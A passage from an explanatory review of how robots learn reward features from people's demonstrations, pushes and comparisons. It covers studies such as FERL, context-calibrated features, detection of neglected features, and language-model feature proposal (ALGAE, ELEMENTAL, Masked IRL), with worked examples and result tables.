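|---|---|---|
| All but one | closer to the true reward than the network | closer to the true reward than the network |
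| None | closer to the true reward than the network | no reliable advantage |

When only one feature was missing, FERL's reward improved with more traces, while the network's reward showed no such trend with more demonstrations. When the robot started with no features, the network did well if the true reward depended only on the distance to the table. It did worse than FERL when the reward combined two or three expert-taught features.

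Novices' features were less accurate, and FERL's advantage disappeared when a reward combined several of them. The comparison favoured the network, because experts had recorded its demonstrations on the real arm. But experts also supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so the study doesn't show that novices can teach a whole reward. The researchers told participants which features to teach. People may find it harder to identify what bothers them about a robot's movement, or to find a path along which something as vague as comfort steadily falls.

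### Features whose effect depends on context

A feature for closeness to a stove has the same weight whether the stove is hot or cold. Adding heat as a separate feature doesn't help, for the same reason that separate features for speed and police cars failed on the simulated highway. The product c × h does help, where c is closeness and h is heat, both between 0 and 1. With a weight of −4, a robot at a closeness of 0.5 loses no reward when the stove is off, 1 when it is half on and 2 when it is fully on.

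*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) replaces such a formula with a network that learns the relationship from a person's comparisons of pairs of states. The person chooses the state that better respects the feature, or says that the two are equal. For example, if the stove is off in both states, they are equal whatever the distances. The network takes the original feature and the whole state, and outputs an adjusted value called a calibrated feature. The reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, so people who trade off safety and speed differently can use the same features with different weights.

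In simulations with a robot arm, the researchers compared this method with a network that learned a shared representation from the preferences of up to 50 simulated people. Both learned their representations from the same number of questions. Learning new rewards to the same accuracy then took a tenth as many comparisons with the calibrated features. With only five to ten comparisons, the rewards learned from these features were up to 15 per cent more accurate. The gap was wider when only one of the three features depended on context than when all three did, because the method could devote every question to that one feature.

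The method didn't fully solve its motivating example. With heat allowed to take any value, the learned feature still varied with distance when the stove was off. The researchers attribute this to choosing questions at random, which left important situations poorly covered.

Twelve people then answered 100 questions about each of two features of a robot carrying a utensil. After only 25 questions, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. The ratings rose again at 50 questions and levelled off. Six people had similar views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, but the other six had five different views among them. A feature that suits most people may therefore not suit the person using the robot.

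### Finding features that people neglected to demonstrate

A robot can also have the right feature and still learn nothing about it. Someone guiding an arm may concentrate on keeping the cup level and forget about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person attended to it:

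P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory. If the person pays no attention to feature i (βᵢ = 0), its weight wᵢ has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot can't infer wᵢ from them. The person would behave the same way if they paid full attention to the feature but didn't care about it (wᵢ = 0).

The robot can at least detect that one of them may be present, because a feature that nobody is controlling tends to vary. Its variance over n demonstrations is

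variance = Σ (value − average)² / (n − 1)

Consider four invented demonstrations, with one tilt and one distance for each:

| Demonstration | Tilt of cup (degrees) | Distance from laptop (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 50 |
| Average | 2.5 | 30 |
| Variance | 0.33 | 333 |

For tilt, each value is 0.5 from the average, so the squared differences add up to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 0.33. For distance, the squared differences are 400, 100, 100 and 400, and dividing their sum by 3 gives 333.

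These variances aren't directly comparable because they depend on the units. In metres, the variance of the distance would be 0.033, less than that of the tilt. The method therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and records the variances that each group produces. Suppose the typical variance of the tilt is 1 with attention and 25 without, and that of the distance is 100 with attention and 400 without. If sample variances follow a chi-squared distribution, as they roughly did in the simulations, the observed variance of the tilt is about 77 times more likely with attention than without, while that of the distance is about five times more likely without attention than with it.

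The method then scores every possible set of neglected features. If all four sets were equally likely beforehand, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the person neglected only the distance and a 16 per cent chance that they neglected neither feature. The calculation treats the features as independent, which is often wrong. If the table is crowded, for instance, keeping the cup away from the laptop may force it closer to a person.

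The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person consistently keeps away from the laptop, the learned weight will favour distance. If they don't care about the distance, the new demonstrations should show no consistent pattern and the weight should stay near zero. To fit the weights, the method gives the laptop feature a low βᵢ in the original demonstrations and a high one in the new ones, and does the opposite for the other features.

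### Do explanations lead to better demonstrations?

In simulations, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. To see whether explanations also help real people, the researchers had 12 participants guide an arm carrying a mug under three conditions. The robot gave no guidance, showed the movement it currently thought best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in every condition. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best available movements:

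| Condition | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation improved the reward, and it did significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). But the gain was just 2 per cent of the range and depended on how the method weighted the new demonstrations. Without the separate βᵢ values, the explained demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used those values, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by justifying the assumption about what people were attending to. Workload and preference did not differ significantly either.

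Naming a feature doesn't make clear what to demonstrate about it. Some participants who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop kept the mug as far from it as possible. Others moved closer to the laptop, apparently to show what distance was safe.

The study also left out two parts of the method. The robot always named the right feature, so the researchers didn't test whether it could detect neglect in real people. They told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody could be indifferent to one. They suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

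### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows a teacher two movements and asks which is better. A teacher who has already struggled to give a demonstration therefore doesn't have to give another.

Standard active learning chooses comparisons that should reveal the most about the weights. It can start from demonstrations, but it then also starts with their mistakes. If someone ignored the laptop, the robot may be fairly sure that laptops don't matter, and must spend its first questions correcting that belief. The new method divides the features into three groups and edits the starting distribution:

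| Features | Starting belief about their weights |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | no preference for any value |
| Irrelevant to the task | close to zero |

The robot then chooses questions by their expected information. Suppose it assigns equal probability to weights of 0 and −2 on closeness to a person. If two movements are equally close, the answer gives no information about this weight. If their closeness differs by 1, someone with a weight of −2 prefers the more distant movement 88 per cent of the time, and someone with a weight of 0 does so half the time, so the answer gives 0.13 bits on average. With a difference of 3, it gives 0.30 bits. Since the underspecified weights are the most uncertain, the robot tends to choose movements that differ on the corresponding features.

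The researchers tested this in 20 configurations of two simulated scenes, with one or two underspecified features. On average, the method scored 13.0 per cent higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one of the scenes with two underspecified features. Mistakes in the grouping hurt performance at first, because when the robot wrongly treated a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified, it discarded what it had learned about that feature and had to recover it through questions.

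The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation, this helped at first, but when only one feature was underspecified, the learned reward later got worse. The simulated people ignored every other feature, so their answers didn't show how to balance the named feature against the rest. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns but haven't yet tested this.

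Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two features, with and without the edited starting distribution and explanations, each varied separately. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than separately (p = 0.002). Explanations lowered the workload from about 25 to 17 on the 100-point scale and made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer them, and some disliked having to focus on one feature. As in the earlier study, the robot already knew which features were underspecified. The study is therefore good evidence for asking explained comparisons once a robot has identified those features, but it doesn't show how well the whole system works.

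Physical demand was also much lower for comparisons (3.8) than for the guided demonstrations in the earlier study (31.7). The difference in overall workload was not significant, and the two studies had different participants.

A further test with a real robot arm carrying a knife showed that the formula for a feature still matters. The feature measured distance to the centre of the stove, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well.

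### Language models that propose features

All of these comparisons need a list of features to ask about, which a language model can suggest from a description of the task. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions (2024)* similarly uses a language model to choose which parts of the state matter before a robot learns a skill from scratch.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, found that lists based only on a description tend to contain many irrelevant features. Their method, ALGAE, also shows the model what the person did:

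1. The robot finds the best trajectory under its current reward.
2. The language model, GPT-4o, compares this trajectory with the person's demonstration and names one feature that explains the difference.
3. The model writes code that calculates the feature from the raw state.
4. Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights, and the process repeats if the robot's behaviour still differs too much from the demonstration.

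In one test, the researchers left out one feature that mattered to a robot arm carrying coffee, then moved the relevant object after training. A score of 1 is the best available trajectory and 0 the worst:

| Method | Distance from laptop | Height above table | Cup upright | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists features, IRL sets weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
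| Model chooses features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IRL on the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Comparing trajectories helped a lot with the laptop and hardly at all with the person. Each score averages only three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Even a list written without seeing a demonstration did better than learning from the raw state, which suggests the model's general knowledge was useful. But to decide when to stop, ALGAE compared the robot with the demonstration on the true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. Someone would have to watch the robot and judge whether any features were still missing.

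In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) give a model images of a demonstration as well as text. The model writes the features as Python code. IRL sets their weights, because the researchers argue that language models are poor at such numerical trade-offs. If the robot's feature totals differ from the demonstration's, the model receives both sets and revises its code. This raised success by 42.3 per cent over earlier methods on standard simulated robot tasks.

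However, feature totals reveal less about a missing feature than whole trajectories do. If the totals match despite bad behaviour, as in the row of five squares, nothing prompts the model to revise its list. ALGAE could still detect the difference, because its model compares whole trajectories.

*GRACE* writes the whole reward as code, using an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate programs. People can read and test this code, but because there is no separate step for fitting weights, the model has to get the trade-offs right as well as the features.

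### How often is the model's list wrong?

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, measured this for a robot arm whose state consists of 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand, a laptop and a person. GPT-4o marked each number as relevant or irrelevant to a given instruction. The researchers tested clear instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and ambiguous ones, such as "Stay away". They also had GPT-5 clarify the ambiguous instructions by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path.

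| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were not | Share of relevant numbers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 21% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 47% | 9% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 30% | 12% |

With clear instructions, the model included irrelevant numbers but missed no relevant ones. Clarifying ambiguous instructions removed many of the irrelevant numbers but slightly increased the share of relevant ones it missed. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The cases were also simple, since each preference concerned only the table, the laptop or the person.

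How much a mistake matters depends on what the learner does with the list. Hwang and colleagues add random noise to each number the model marks irrelevant and penalise the reward network if its output changes. The network can still use a rejected number if the demonstrations support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. If the rejected numbers were set to zero instead, the learner could never use one that the model had wrongly rejected.

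With the model's lists, deleting numbers worked poorly, but the penalty still worked well. On a real robot arm, the researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost by choosing its movements with the learned reward. Compared with a network that received the instruction but no list, the penalty reduced this loss by 59.4 per cent with perfect lists and by 44.8 per cent with the model's, so the model's mistakes removed about a quarter of the improvement.

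### When the model leaves out what someone cares about

Both 2026 methods by Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to discard irrelevant features before the robot asks any questions. This spares people pointless questions and reduces the number of possible sets of neglected features, which is 256 for eight features but only 16 for four. The prompt tells the model to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to discard the feature if unsure.

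The simulations couldn't show the harm this might do, because the distractors were objects, such as an apple, a bowl and a fork, that the simulated people never cared about. But suppose the bowl is a family heirloom and its owner wants the coffee kept well away from it. Most people wouldn't consider the bowl important, so the model could follow its instructions and still discard the feature this person cares about most.

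In the first method, the robot would then never ask about the bowl or check whether the owner had neglected it. If every demonstration kept well away from the bowl, the robot might attribute this to another feature, such as distance from the laptop.

The second method makes the model's mistakes easier to correct. It asks the model about each feature ten times, and only if most of the answers call the feature irrelevant does it start the weight near zero, without removing it. The more the model's answers disagree, the more easily later comparisons can change the weight. But once the robot tells the owner to focus on the laptop, the method assumes that the owner's answers ignore every other feature, so even a consistent preference for movements far from the bowl has no effect on the bowl's weight.

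ALGAE could recover the bowl as a feature by detecting that the demonstrations avoid it. But Peng and colleagues warn that their method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants, and the two are most likely to differ when the person wants something unusual.

More demonstrations can make up for an irrelevant feature but not for a missing one, so a safer prompt would tell the language model to keep doubtful features, and the robot could ask the owner about them. With FERL, the owner can also push the arm away from the bowl and teach the feature with a few traces, even if the language model missed it.
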